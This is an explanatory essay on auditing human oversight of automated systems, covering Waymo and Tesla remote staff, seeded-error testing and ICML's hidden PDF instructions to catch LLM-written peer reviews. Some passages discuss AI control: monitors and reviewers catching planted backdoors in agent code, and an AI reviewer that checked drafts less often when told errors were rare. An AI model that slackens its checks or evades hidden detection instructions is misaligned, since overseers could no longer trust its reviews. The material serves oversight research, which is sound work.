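The same test shows how human approval combines with auto mode, Anthropic's automated check. Auto mode missed 11.0% of the commands and people missed 86.4%, so 9.5% would get past both if their misses were independent. In fact, 10.4% did, because people did worse on the commands that auto mode missed. The difference is small only because people caught so few commands of either kind. If more capable reviewers also did worse on the commands that auto mode missed, multiplying the two rates could greatly underestimate how many get past both.

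An agent's record under human supervision has the same weakness as the prescription service's 99% figure. If Claude Code has caused few accidents while asking for permission, users may have prevented some by rejecting a few of its requests. The record would be good evidence for continuing to use the agent with approvals, but weaker evidence for letting it work unattended.

Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, but its experiment didn't test such reviews. To rely on them in a safety case, Anthropic would need to measure how many bad changes the engineers responsible for those systems catch, especially bad changes that auto mode lets through.

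## Who is blamed when a mixed human and machine system fails

When software and people both contribute to a failure, early accounts often blame only one of them. A company will then retrain the remote human agent or change the code, depending on which it blames, and leave part of the problem in place.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States but doesn't regulate companies. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of how an empty Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, on the morning of January 12, 2026.

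| Who or what | Action |
|---|---|
| School bus | Stopped to pick up students, with red lights flashing and two stop arms out |
| Waymo car | Coming the other way, stopped before any other vehicle did |
| Three human drivers | Passed the bus in the lane beside it |
| Waymo car | Sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" |
| Fourth human driver | Passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road |
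| Remote agent in Novi, Michigan | Answered "No" |
| Waymo car | Drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out |
| Fifth human driver | Followed the Waymo car past the bus |

No crash occurred. Two days after the NTSB released this account, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The NTSB had not determined this, and says it is still working out the probable cause.

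The agent's answer was wrong, but "human error" leaves out what the car did. Its software had already stopped for the bus, and its cameras presumably had the lights and stop arms in view. The software then gave a one-word answer more weight than whatever had made it stop. If the software always makes the final decision, as Waymo maintains, then it made the decision to pass the bus.

Calling the failure an "AI error" is incomplete too. The software stopped the car and queried the agent, two precautions that five human drivers didn't take. If the agent had answered "Yes", the car would probably have stayed stopped.

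The question may also have contributed. It combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are on, so a "No" doesn't show which part the agent was denying. The NTSB has not said what the agent could see or for how long. Strobing lights can look dark in a single video frame, although the stop arms would still have been visible.

How far the software should have trusted the answer depends on how sure it was beforehand. Let *p* be its estimate, before asking, that the signals are active, and let agents answer wrongly with probability *ε* in either direction. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

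*pε* / (*pε* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *ε*)).

Suppose agents are wrong 5% of the time. If the software had estimated a 50% chance that the signals were active, a "No" would lower it to 5%. If it had estimated 90%, a "No" would lower it only to 32%, which is far too high to drive past children to save a short wait. The NTSB has not published the software's estimate, so it is unclear whether accepting the answer was reasonable.

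The other drivers may have influenced the car or the agent. Reuters reported that the passing vehicles "prompted" the car to send its question (Shepardson, in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). That is plausible, since detecting three cars passing a bus could lower the software's confidence in its reading of the signals. But the NTSB gives only a sequence of events, and its wording leaves unclear whether the question came before or after the first three cars.

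### Where the agent was

Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that much of Congress's concern about remote staff has been about distance, since some of Waymo's agents are 8,500 miles away in the Philippines. But the agent who gave the wrong answer in the Austin incident worked in Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain this failure.

One mistake in Austin doesn't show that Waymo's American offices are worse than its overseas ones. Waymo would have to publish error rates for each office to settle that. The mistake is also irrelevant to Senator Markey's other argument, quoted in Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, that hostile actors could more easily seize an overseas office.

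### An earlier fault in the software

Waymo cars had been passing school buses in Austin for months before the January incident, and the company had traced some of those cases to its code. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software was designed not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include school buses. An update released in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other vehicles would do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behavior and finished installing a fix on November 17.

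In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman doubts that this explains all the cases. He points out that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or even slowed, so it can't have stopped and then driven on. He also notes that a bus loading children is stationary, so "getting out of its way" is a poor reason to move.

The fix didn't end the violations. In November 2026 NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified came after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents.

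One possible reason, suggested by the January incident, is that wrong answers from remote agents caused some of the later violations. Correcting how the software treats priority vehicles could not have prevented those. The correction might have exposed the problem, because a car that no longer drives off on its own has more time to request help from an agent. To test this, NHTSA would need to know how many of the later cases involved a remote agent.

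Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. That is some evidence of improvement, but schools close for the summer, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation. Austin's buses have cameras, but reports from Atlanta have depended on bystanders.

The NTSB has since added a March 25 incident, in which a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put its release in 2027 or early 2028.

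### Tesla's missing remote drivers

In Austin, the public learned about the agent within two months. Tesla's crash reports hid the human role for much longer. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Each report has fixed fields, such as speed and the type of driver or operator, and a written narrative. Of the companies operating such cars, only Tesla redacted every narrative, saying they contained confidential business information.

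In May 2026 Tesla published its 17 crash narratives, including two about crashes in Austin that happened while a remote employee was driving. In July 2025, a safety monitor in the car asked for help because the software wouldn't proceed. The remote driver took control, sped up, turned left and drove over a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that neither car had passengers.

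Tesla later reported a third such crash, from May 2026, which Electrek describes in *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. A car had stopped on a dead-end road in Houston. As the remote driver tried to get it out, the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. This was the first report in which Tesla entered "Remote" as the operator type. In its other reports, Tesla had either left the field blank or named someone in the car.

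In the crash described in the July report, the software had stopped and a remote driver then steered the car into a fence. Before the narratives came out, the report showed an automated car hitting a fixed object at low speed, so a reader would naturally have concluded that the software had steered. This made the software look worse at avoiding fences than it was, but readers also couldn't learn how it had got stuck.

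The narratives also helped Tesla, because they showed that other drivers were at fault in most of its crashes, typically for rear-ending or sideswiping its cars. Tesla had kept the narratives secret on the grounds that disclosure would harm it financially, but the evidence it withheld was mostly in its favor.

Tesla doesn't disclose how many times its staff have driven cars remotely, so the three reported crashes can't be turned into a crash rate. Three would be a good record for 10,000 remote interventions but a terrible one for ten. Electrek observes that every remote intervention to appear in a crash report ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out the interventions that didn't.

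*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter analysis of NHTSA's data, gives a newer count of five crashes under remote driving among 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, or about 12%. Tesla left the remote operator out of the operator field in two of the five. Those are probably the two oldest, since Electrek identifies the Houston crash as the first that Tesla marked correctly. If so, Tesla has filled in the field correctly since May.

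Another field is still misleading. According to Motorhead, Tesla listed its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes. This may be correct, because the federal order covers crashes in which the system was on at any time during the preceding 30 seconds. Without that rule, a company could keep a crash out of the data by having a person take over just before impact. But an analyst who counts "engaged" crashes as software failures will blame the software for what the remote drivers did.

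The fixed fields and the narrative can also contradict each other. In a report from June 2026, Tesla wrote that its car had stopped before an SUV reversed into it, but recorded the car's own movement as "Backing". Anyone deciding who was at fault would have to see the video or the car's data.

### The moral crumple zone

Once a person's role becomes public, they may get more blame than they deserve. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone folds in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator, who had little control over what the system did, absorbs the moral and legal damage and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

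The best-known example among self-driving cars is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* describes how a test vehicle with a safety driver aboard struck a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. The pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, died. The car belonged to Uber, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

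The NTSB's full 2019 report on the crash found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it couldn't predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had programmed to prevent needless hard stops. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

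Vasquez was looking down for much of the final stretch before the crash, and the NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

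This outcome fits Elish's description, because the only person convicted was Vasquez, the operator in the car, who had not chosen the braking delay or the smaller crew. She was still partly at fault, since watching the road was her job, and the NTSB named her failure to do it as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Uber also reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family. An operator who is partly at fault can still be a moral crumple zone if their share of the blame exceeds their share of the control.

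The agent in Novi could be blamed in a similar way. If Waymo disciplined that person and changed nothing else, the next agent would get the same two-part question. Tesla's remote drivers are also exposed to blame because they have to steer using a delayed camera feed.

Blame is most useful when it falls on someone who can prevent a repeat. Koopman quotes an Austin school police official as saying that about 98% of drivers cited for passing a school bus in one semester did not get a second citation. Those drivers could change their own behavior, but a ticket won't change how a Waymo car drives unless the company changes the software, its instructions to agents, or both.

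### A method for attributing a failure

A useful investigation starts with a timeline of the information available to each person and each part of the software, what each could do, and what each did. The Austin table above is a partial example. The timeline should start before the day of the failure, because some important decisions are made much earlier. A timeline that began when Herzberg stepped into the road would omit Uber's decision to delay braking.

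The investigator then asks whether the failure would still have happened without the human action, and whether it would still have happened without the machine action. If someone's mistake was to do nothing, as with Vasquez, the investigator asks instead whether the failure would have happened if that person had acted.

| Case | Without the human action | Without the machine action |
|---|---|---|
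| Austin, January 2026 | No wrong "No": the car keeps waiting or decides alone | The car doesn't act on the "No": no violation |
| Tesla, July 2025 | Nobody drives remotely: the car stays stuck, with no crash | The software doesn't get stuck: nobody takes over, and probably no crash |
| Tempe, 2018 | Vasquez watches the road: probably no death | The software brakes in time: probably no death |
| Waymo's explanation of the fall 2025 violations | No human action reported | The car stays stopped: no violation |

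When a failure would not have happened without both the human's action and the machine's, neither "human error" nor "AI error" describes it fully. The Tempe crash is a clear example. The car was traveling at about 43 mph and was about 350 feet away when the software first detected Herzberg. A car braking hard from that speed stops in about 90 feet. The NTSB also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

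If the failure would have happened without the human's action but not without the machine's, the machine is the main cause. The reverse result suggests that the person is. If removing either action alone would not have prevented the failure, either each fault was enough to cause it or the investigator has missed a third fault.

Austin's first entry is the uncertain one. The agent's answer was necessary to the violation if the car would otherwise have kept waiting, but it made little difference if the car would soon have passed the bus by itself. Waymo could investigate this by replaying the recorded scene in simulation, first without the "No" and then with a "Yes" in its place.

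These questions identify causes, but not how much blame each party deserves. In Tesla's July crash, the software stopped the car and the remote driver then steered it into a fence. Removing either action would have prevented the collision, but the two were not equally dangerous, because stopping is usually safe. The timeline helps assign blame by showing who had the information, time and power to act differently. It may also shift attention from the remote driver to the managers who chose remote driving to rescue stuck cars.

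### What an incident report should contain

Investigators can't apply this method without records that companies now mostly keep to themselves. The following fields would have answered the main open questions in the Austin and Tesla cases:

| Field | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Who or what controlled steering and speed, second by second | Did the software or a remote driver hit the fence? |
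| Times of the request, the answer and the car's response | Did the agent take one second or 20? |
| Exact wording of the question and answer | Could the agent have misunderstood? |
| Images the remote person saw, and the connection delay | Were the lights and stop arms visible? |
| The software's estimate before and after the answer | Did it have reason to reject the advice? |
| The remote person's role, location and recent workload | Could training, distance or fatigue have mattered? |
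| Software version and instructions to staff | Has the company already changed what went wrong? |

NHTSA had already asked Waymo for some of this almost six weeks before the January incident. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requested the software version in each school bus case, an explanation of the software's decision and all video of any remote assistance. If a supervisor was aboard, NHTSA also wanted the full exchange between the supervisor and remote staff. For cars without a supervisor aboard, it asked only at what point the system had requested help. It did not ask for each agent's location or workload.

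That letter was a one-time demand in an investigation. Routine crash reports contain much less information, and the Austin incident would not have required one because there was no crash. California's new reports have a similar gap, since they don't cover a car that gets bad advice and keeps driving. Regulators could close it by requiring a report whenever a driverless car breaks a serious traffic law, even if it doesn't hit anything.

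Public reports should say whether the remote worker was advising or driving. That is not a trade secret worth protecting, and the other companies' detailed narratives show that disclosure is practical. Companies can reasonably object to publishing detailed engineering data, and NHTSA could keep some fields confidential. Reports should also leave out the worker's name, because including it would make it easier to blame an individual without making the system easier to fix.

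## How an audit can find out who did the work

Incident reports cover only the cases that went wrong, but an auditor can examine ordinary cases too. An auditor who suspects hidden labor has to find out how much of the work people did. In a case of suspected nominal review, everyone agrees that a person took part, so the auditor has to find out whether that person affected the outcome.

### Invoices and staff hours

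An auditor looking for hidden labor can start by comparing the hours people worked, as shown in payroll records and contractors' invoices, with the number of tasks the system completed. Suppose a company says that its software handles 98% of its 50,000 monthly orders alone, and that people spend two minutes on each of the rest. People would then work about 33 hours a month. If a call center bills the company for 1,500 hours for the month, its workers had time to handle 45,000 orders at that rate.

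Workers may have handled fewer requests than their hours would allow, because they wait between requests and some may label training data. Their hours therefore give only an upper limit on runtime labor. Contracts and work instructions can show what the company hired people to do.

A company could defeat this test by paying workers through an affiliate that the auditor doesn't know about. Some labor, such as the help that restaurant employees gave Presto's software, never appears in the company's financial records. To find it, the auditor can list every user account with permission to enter or change an order and ask who uses each one.

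### Event logs

An auditor with access to the system's logs can pick finished orders and trace each one back to see whether a person worked on it. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) proposes records of this kind for AI agents in drug development. The records would show which sources an agent consulted, which tools it used and which decisions it left to people. The researchers found that many existing standards mention audit trails, but few define how to reconstruct an agent's intermediate steps.

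Robotaxi and driverless-truck companies already keep much of this information. Interiano told Senator Markey that Aurora starts recording as soon as a remote specialist opens the assistance software, and links the session to that person's user ID. Waymo wrote to Markey that it logs every interaction between an agent and a car, and tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing. An auditor could probably calculate an autonomy rate per trip from these records without asking Waymo to collect anything new.

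The auditor should draw the sample from customers' receipts or trip records rather than the log, because a sample of the log would miss any case the log leaves out. A company could also let workers act through the software's account, so that their entries look automatic. Login records might expose this, for example if the account completes difficult orders only while 40 people are signed in.

A small sample is enough to refute a badly exaggerated claim. If people handle a share *f* of orders, the chance of finding at least one such order in a sample of *n* is

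1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses the same calculation for audits that check whether a laboratory's staff still understand research that AI has produced. With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If people handle 5% of orders, an auditor who traces 17 orders has a 58% chance of finding at least one that a person handled, and would need to trace 90 to reach 99%.

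### Delays seen from outside

A customer or journalist with no access to the company can time its responses. People slow down when a queue builds up, when shifts change and on public holidays. To look for these delays, they can send easy and hard requests at different hours and compare the response times. If most answers arrive in two seconds but some take 40, a person may be producing the slow ones. The evidence is stronger if the slow answers get slower on a holiday in the country where the company's contractor is based.

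Delay alone doesn't prove that a person did the work, because servers also slow down under heavy use and a model may need longer for a hard request. For example, Waymo told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the area affected by the San Francisco power outage at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Observers timing those cars at dark traffic lights would have needed to time only cars with a clear way ahead, because heavier traffic at the peak could also have lengthened waits. If those cars still waited longer at the peak, that would have suggested they were sharing a queue for human help.

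A company can hide the pattern by delaying every answer equally or by hiring enough staff to prevent queues. Waymo's typical shifts overlap by an hour, which is sensible but would also make a shift change hard to notice from outside. Testers should use ordinary accounts because a company that recognizes them can put their requests first, as Nate allegedly did for potential investors.

### Disconnecting the staff

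The most direct test is to disconnect the staff from the system and see what it completes without them. The auditor needs the company's cooperation and a place where failures harm nobody, such as a closed track, a simulator or a copy of an ordering system that can't charge anyone's card.

If a car loses its connection during the test and pulls over, it has behaved safely but hasn't shown that it can finish the trip without human help. The auditor should therefore record safe stops and completed trips separately.

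A company could prepare its software for the test route, so the auditor should choose recent live cases at random, including hard ones. The company could also bring in a different group of workers through another connection. Cutting every connection would prevent that, but many systems need online maps or a model on a remote server. For those systems, the auditor would have to allow the necessary connections and inspect what passes through them.

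### Interviews

Workers can describe what the records leave out, such as unwritten instructions or what they do when the queue gets long. Much of what the public knows about Cigna's signatures and the Lavender target lists comes from people who had done the work or seen it done.

The auditor should choose whom to interview and needs a full list of workers, including those employed by contractors. If the company chooses, it can pick loyal employees and coach them. Workers may also have signed confidentiality agreements or fear for their jobs. Aurora says that it doesn't retaliate against employees who report safety concerns, and such a promise would have to cover contractors too. People remember numbers poorly, so interviews are most useful for finding out which records to request.

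### Review times and second opinions

To detect nominal review, an auditor can first check whether a real review is possible. Gaube and colleagues provide a template, intended partly for auditors, for recording who oversees a system and what information, authority and time they have. When they applied it to a hiring system, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight in a way that might let each leave the job to the other.

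An auditor can compare the time reviewers spend on a case with the time needed to read it. This requires the length of each file and the times when the reviewer opened it and made a decision. At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word file takes eight minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it in 30 seconds hasn't read it all. A long review time proves much less, because the file may have been open while the reviewer did something else, and a company can raise its average by making staff wait before they click.

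An audit needs to average human effort separately for approvals and rejections, because a combined average would hide rejections made with almost no review. The UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, found that a hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's whole application but reject another candidate with one click because of a low automated score. Chambers reports that the regulator spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realizing it. Talking to employers can reveal this misunderstanding but can't measure how many candidates it affects.

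A slower but more informative test is to have independent experts review a random sample of approved cases. The experts shouldn't know what the machine recommended or what the reviewer decided, so the auditor should mix in some rejected cases. Suppose reviewers overrode 200 of 10,000 outputs, and the experts agree that 150 of those were wrong. The experts also check 400 of the 9,800 approvals and find that 12 (3%) were wrong, which suggests about 294 missed errors in total. The estimated detection rate is

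150 / (150 + 294) = 34%.

Because the estimate depends on only 12 missed errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 50%.

The audit sample must include cases that the machine didn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the main US food-assistance program. Even when the AI found every error it could, only 21 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors if reviewers relied on its flags. Adding ordinary reviews raised the number to 27, because those reviews can find kinds of errors that the AI can't detect.

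A company can bias this test by supplying the sample or by giving the experts the same incomplete summary its reviewers saw. Good records make such bias harder. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record what kind of human review each piece of AI-produced research or code received, how much AI helped with that review, and which defects were found later.

### Fake threats in airport X-rays

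Expert re-review is expensive when errors are rare. An auditor can instead place known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, in the reviewers' queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports have long done this with *threat image projection*, in which software inserts an X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. When a security officer spots it and presses a button, the system reveals that the threat was fake. The officer then checks the bag again without the added picture. Hofer and Schwaninger explain that an officer who doesn't respond in time gets a message about the miss.

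In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The software added a threat to 2.9% of bags. The researchers checked whether the officers' scores were valid by comparing them with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

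An officer whose score for catching projected threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of catching the real item in a covert test. But officers caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for projected threats. The scores are therefore better for comparing officers, or tracking their performance over time, than for predicting what share of real threats they will catch.

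The scores also rose over the four years. Officers may have become more skilled, but they may also have started to recognize the pictures. Each collection had about 1,000 pictures, and the airport said it replaced at least 10% of them a year. As more officers scored near the maximum, it took more projected threats to tell them apart. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between officers. Reaching that level took 93 projected threats per officer in the first six months and 189 in the last six.

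Seeding errors can also change the behavior the auditor wants to measure. People are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, and fake threats partly counteract this by making threats more common, which is what airports want. But an auditor who seeds errors for a week and then leaves may measure attention that lasts only that week. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found something similar in an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial drafts more often when it was told to expect more errors. When the stated error rate was 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four cases. This is another reason to keep seeding errors for as long as a company relies on the result, although it isn't evidence about people.

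### How many errors to seed

Suppose reviewers catch all 60 errors that an auditor seeds. They may still miss some errors in future. If their true miss rate is *m*, the chance that they catch all 60 is

(1 − *m*)^60.

If reviewers miss 5% of errors, they have a 4.6% chance of catching all 60 errors that an auditor seeds. If they do catch all 60, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that their miss rate is below about 5%. More generally, when reviewers catch all *n* seeded errors, the upper limit on their miss rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*.

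| Errors seeded | Errors missed | Upper limit on miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

These limits apply to the team as a whole. If 20 reviewers share the 60 errors equally, each sees only three. A reviewer who misses half of all errors still has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three.

The auditor also needs to include cases known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every seeded error. Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false-alarm rate because the airport's system didn't separate false alarms from bags that officers stopped for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid.

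### Making seeded errors realistic

If seeded errors look different from real ones, reviewers can learn to spot that difference rather than the errors themselves. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* with 83 airport officers and 600 projected threats. About one image in six looked artificial. In one, a laptop, a watch and a belt lay straight in a tray while the bomb sat at an odd angle. Such poor alignment made threats easier to catch. They estimate that without it, the miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

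That distortion is small, but it could be much larger if every seeded error had the same giveaway, such as an invented customer who appears nowhere else in the company's records.

The detection rate an audit reports can depend heavily on which errors the auditor plants. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put errors into scientific papers and asked AI systems to review them. One system caught 53% of the numerical errors but only 9% of the citation errors. An auditor who planted only numerical errors would have reported a detection rate about six times as high as one who planted only citation errors. Most of the systems also caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones.

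Auditors should base seeded errors on the system's real failures, in roughly the proportions in which they occur, and report which kinds they used. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that even then, the test measures only the kinds of error that someone thought to seed. An attacker could choose another kind.

An audit's result also depends on where the auditor plants the errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a hidden backdoor in a code change, across everything a company's AI agents do. It estimates that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. If automated monitors send reviewers 30% of the flaws and the reviewers catch 90% of those, the monitors and reviewers together catch 27% of all the flaws, but a test that planted flaws only in the reviewers' queue would give a catch rate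 of 90%.

A company can defeat the test by warning its reviewers, choosing easy errors or putting its best people on duty that day. The auditor should keep the list of errors secret and spread the errors over several months. In its guidance on *Human review*, the ICO suggests a version called "mystery shopping", in which an organization gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether they disagree with the AI.

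### Keeping seeded errors from causing harm

A refusal of medical care that an auditor seeds as a test must never reach a patient. The software should give each seeded error a mark that reviewers can't see, and block the error after the reviewer decides, whatever the decision. If the auditor altered a real case to create the error, the original must go back for a normal review, just as airport officers check a bag again after a test image is removed from its X-ray.

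Live testing would be too dangerous for some systems. An auditor shouldn't send false camera images to an agent who is advising a car with passengers in it. But Waymo already trains its agents with recordings of real events. It could put these in the agents' normal queue and send the answers to the auditor instead of to a car. An agent working on a recording could still keep real cars waiting, so Waymo would have to add staff or avoid busy periods. Adding staff is better because it allows agents to be tested when they are busy and most likely to make mistakes.

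### What TÜV SÜD checked at Waymo

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance program. The announcement and Waymo's later letter to Markey give this account of the audit:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the auditor examine? | Training, working practices, cybersecurity, and whether agents advise the cars or drive them |
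| How? | Partly by visiting a remote assistance facility for several days |
| Against what standard? | The 2023 industry guide to remote assistance |
| Who paid? | Not stated |
| How often do cars get help? | Not stated |
| How often do agents give wrong answers? | Not stated |

The audit supports Waymo's account of what its agents do. The auditor watched people work, which is better than only reading policies. But Waymo has four facilities for this work, and in its letter it mentions a visit to only one. The standard also came from the industry, and Aurora says it led the effort to write the guide's definitions.

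A company can follow every recommended practice and still have staff who often give wrong answers. The wrong answer in the Austin school bus case came two months after the announcement. One mistake doesn't discredit the audit, but the public can't tell from the audit whether agents make such a mistake once in 100 answers or once in 100,000.

Audits of procedures can also miss what happens under unusual load. TÜV SÜD had evaluated Waymo's program for emergency crews before a power outage in December 2025 delayed answers on the hotline those crews use.

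TÜV SÜD also audited how Waymo manages its safety case, including how Waymo writes claims and finds evidence for them. The auditor found that the process met an industry guide and an international standard. A sound process makes a good safety case more likely, but Waymo doesn't say in its announcement that the auditor tested whether the individual claims were true.

### The ICML check for AI-written reviews

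The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which relies on researchers to review each other's papers, carried out one of the largest known checks of whether people had done their own work. In 2026, it allowed some reviewers to use language models to understand papers and polish their reviews, while others had to work without them. Everyone in the second group had either chosen the ban or said they would accept it.

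The organizers hid instructions in the PDF of every paper, where a language model given the file would read them but a person wouldn't see them. The instructions were to include two particular phrases in the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organizers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000. That allows more than ten billion pairs, so an honest reviewer was very unlikely to use the right two by accident. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was pointing it out.

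The check found that 506 reviewers had used language models in 795 reviews despite the ban. ICML rejected 497 papers that these reviewers had submitted, about 2% of all submissions. ICML's *LLM Policy* had warned that breaking the ban could lead to such rejections.

The true number of violations was probably higher, because models didn't always follow the hidden instructions. In trials before the deadline, most models followed them more than 80% of the time. Reviewers could also rewrite the model's text or remove the instructions, which were publicly known for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they may have caught only the most careless users.

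The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. The share among reviewers who had agreed not to use it must therefore be higher. It would be about 2% if half of all reviews came under the ban, but the organizers' account doesn't give the actual number. The organizers also did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews.

The method has two advantages over the signs that OpenAI's contractors look for, such as repetitive wording. It rarely flags an honest person, and it doesn't require monitoring anyone's computer. But it works only when the auditor controls the material that people receive, and people can evade it more easily once they know about it.

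### Independence, secrecy and cost

Companies usually pay for their own certification audits, and an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Payment matters less if the auditor chooses which cases to examine and can publish the main results even if they are bad. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also recommends giving auditors significant discretion over what they audit. A regulator could go further by choosing the auditor and billing the company.

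Companies also object that audit results would reveal trade secrets, as Waymo did when Markey asked for its figures. The objection is fair for logs that show where and why cars get stuck, but much weaker for a single yearly figure, such as the number of remote sessions per trip. Competitors might learn something from that figure, but a company that advertises a service as autonomous has already made a public claim about how autonomous it is. The auditor could see the detailed logs in confidence and publish only the totals.

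Workers have more to lose because most of these tests record what individuals do, and employers may use the results against them. Some airports reward or penalize officers according to how many projected threats they catch. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. If an employer punishes only missed errors, reviewers can protect themselves by rejecting more outputs, including correct ones.

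An audit of the system rarely needs results for individuals. The auditor can tell reviewers that tests will happen, without saying when, and report results for the team. An employer that wants to judge individuals needs far more data. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an officer, and reaching that level took an average of 214 projected threats per person. Even a reliable low score may be due to a quota that leaves ten seconds per case, which retraining the reviewer won't fix.

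The time needed to find real errors depends mainly on how rare they are. If the machine errs 1% of the time, experts would have to check about 6,000 outputs to find 60 errors. At 15 minutes each, that is 1,500 hours. Creating 60 realistic errors might take an hour each, or 60 hours, so seeding is the practical choice for regular testing. An occasional expert review is still worthwhile because it can find kinds of error that nobody thought to seed.

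### A minimum disclosure

Customers and regulators could judge most claims about automation and oversight from four published items. A hypothetical insurer that receives 20,000 claims a week, and has people review those its software doesn't approve, might publish this:

| Item | What the insurer reports |
|---|---|
| Autonomy rate, with its unit | Software completes 85% of claims without human work, counted per claim |
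| Staffing | 20 full-time reviewers, including 5 contractors, handle 3,000 claims a week; claims wait if no reviewer is available |
| Review time | An average of 11 minutes for approvals and for refusals; a typical file takes 8 minutes to read |
| Tested detection rate | Reviewers caught 51 of 60 seeded errors (85%) and wrongly rejected 2% of correct recommendations; the errors were wrong diagnoses, missing records and misread policies |

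The insurer should also state the dates covered and who ran the tests. A company without human reviewers would leave out the last two items and have to stop citing human review as a safeguard.

Some companies already collect much of this. Waymo has published how many agents it has on duty, and it measures their correctness and handling time. Tesla told Markey that trained staff check a random sample of its remote operators' decisions. So both companies probably have an internal estimate of how often their remote staff are wrong, but an independent auditor would need to confirm it.

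Publishing the items together also makes false figures easier to spot. The insurer's 3,000 weekly reviews take 550 hours at 11 minutes each, which 20 full-time reviewers can manage. If it reported the same number and length of reviews but five reviewers, each would have to work 110 hours a week.
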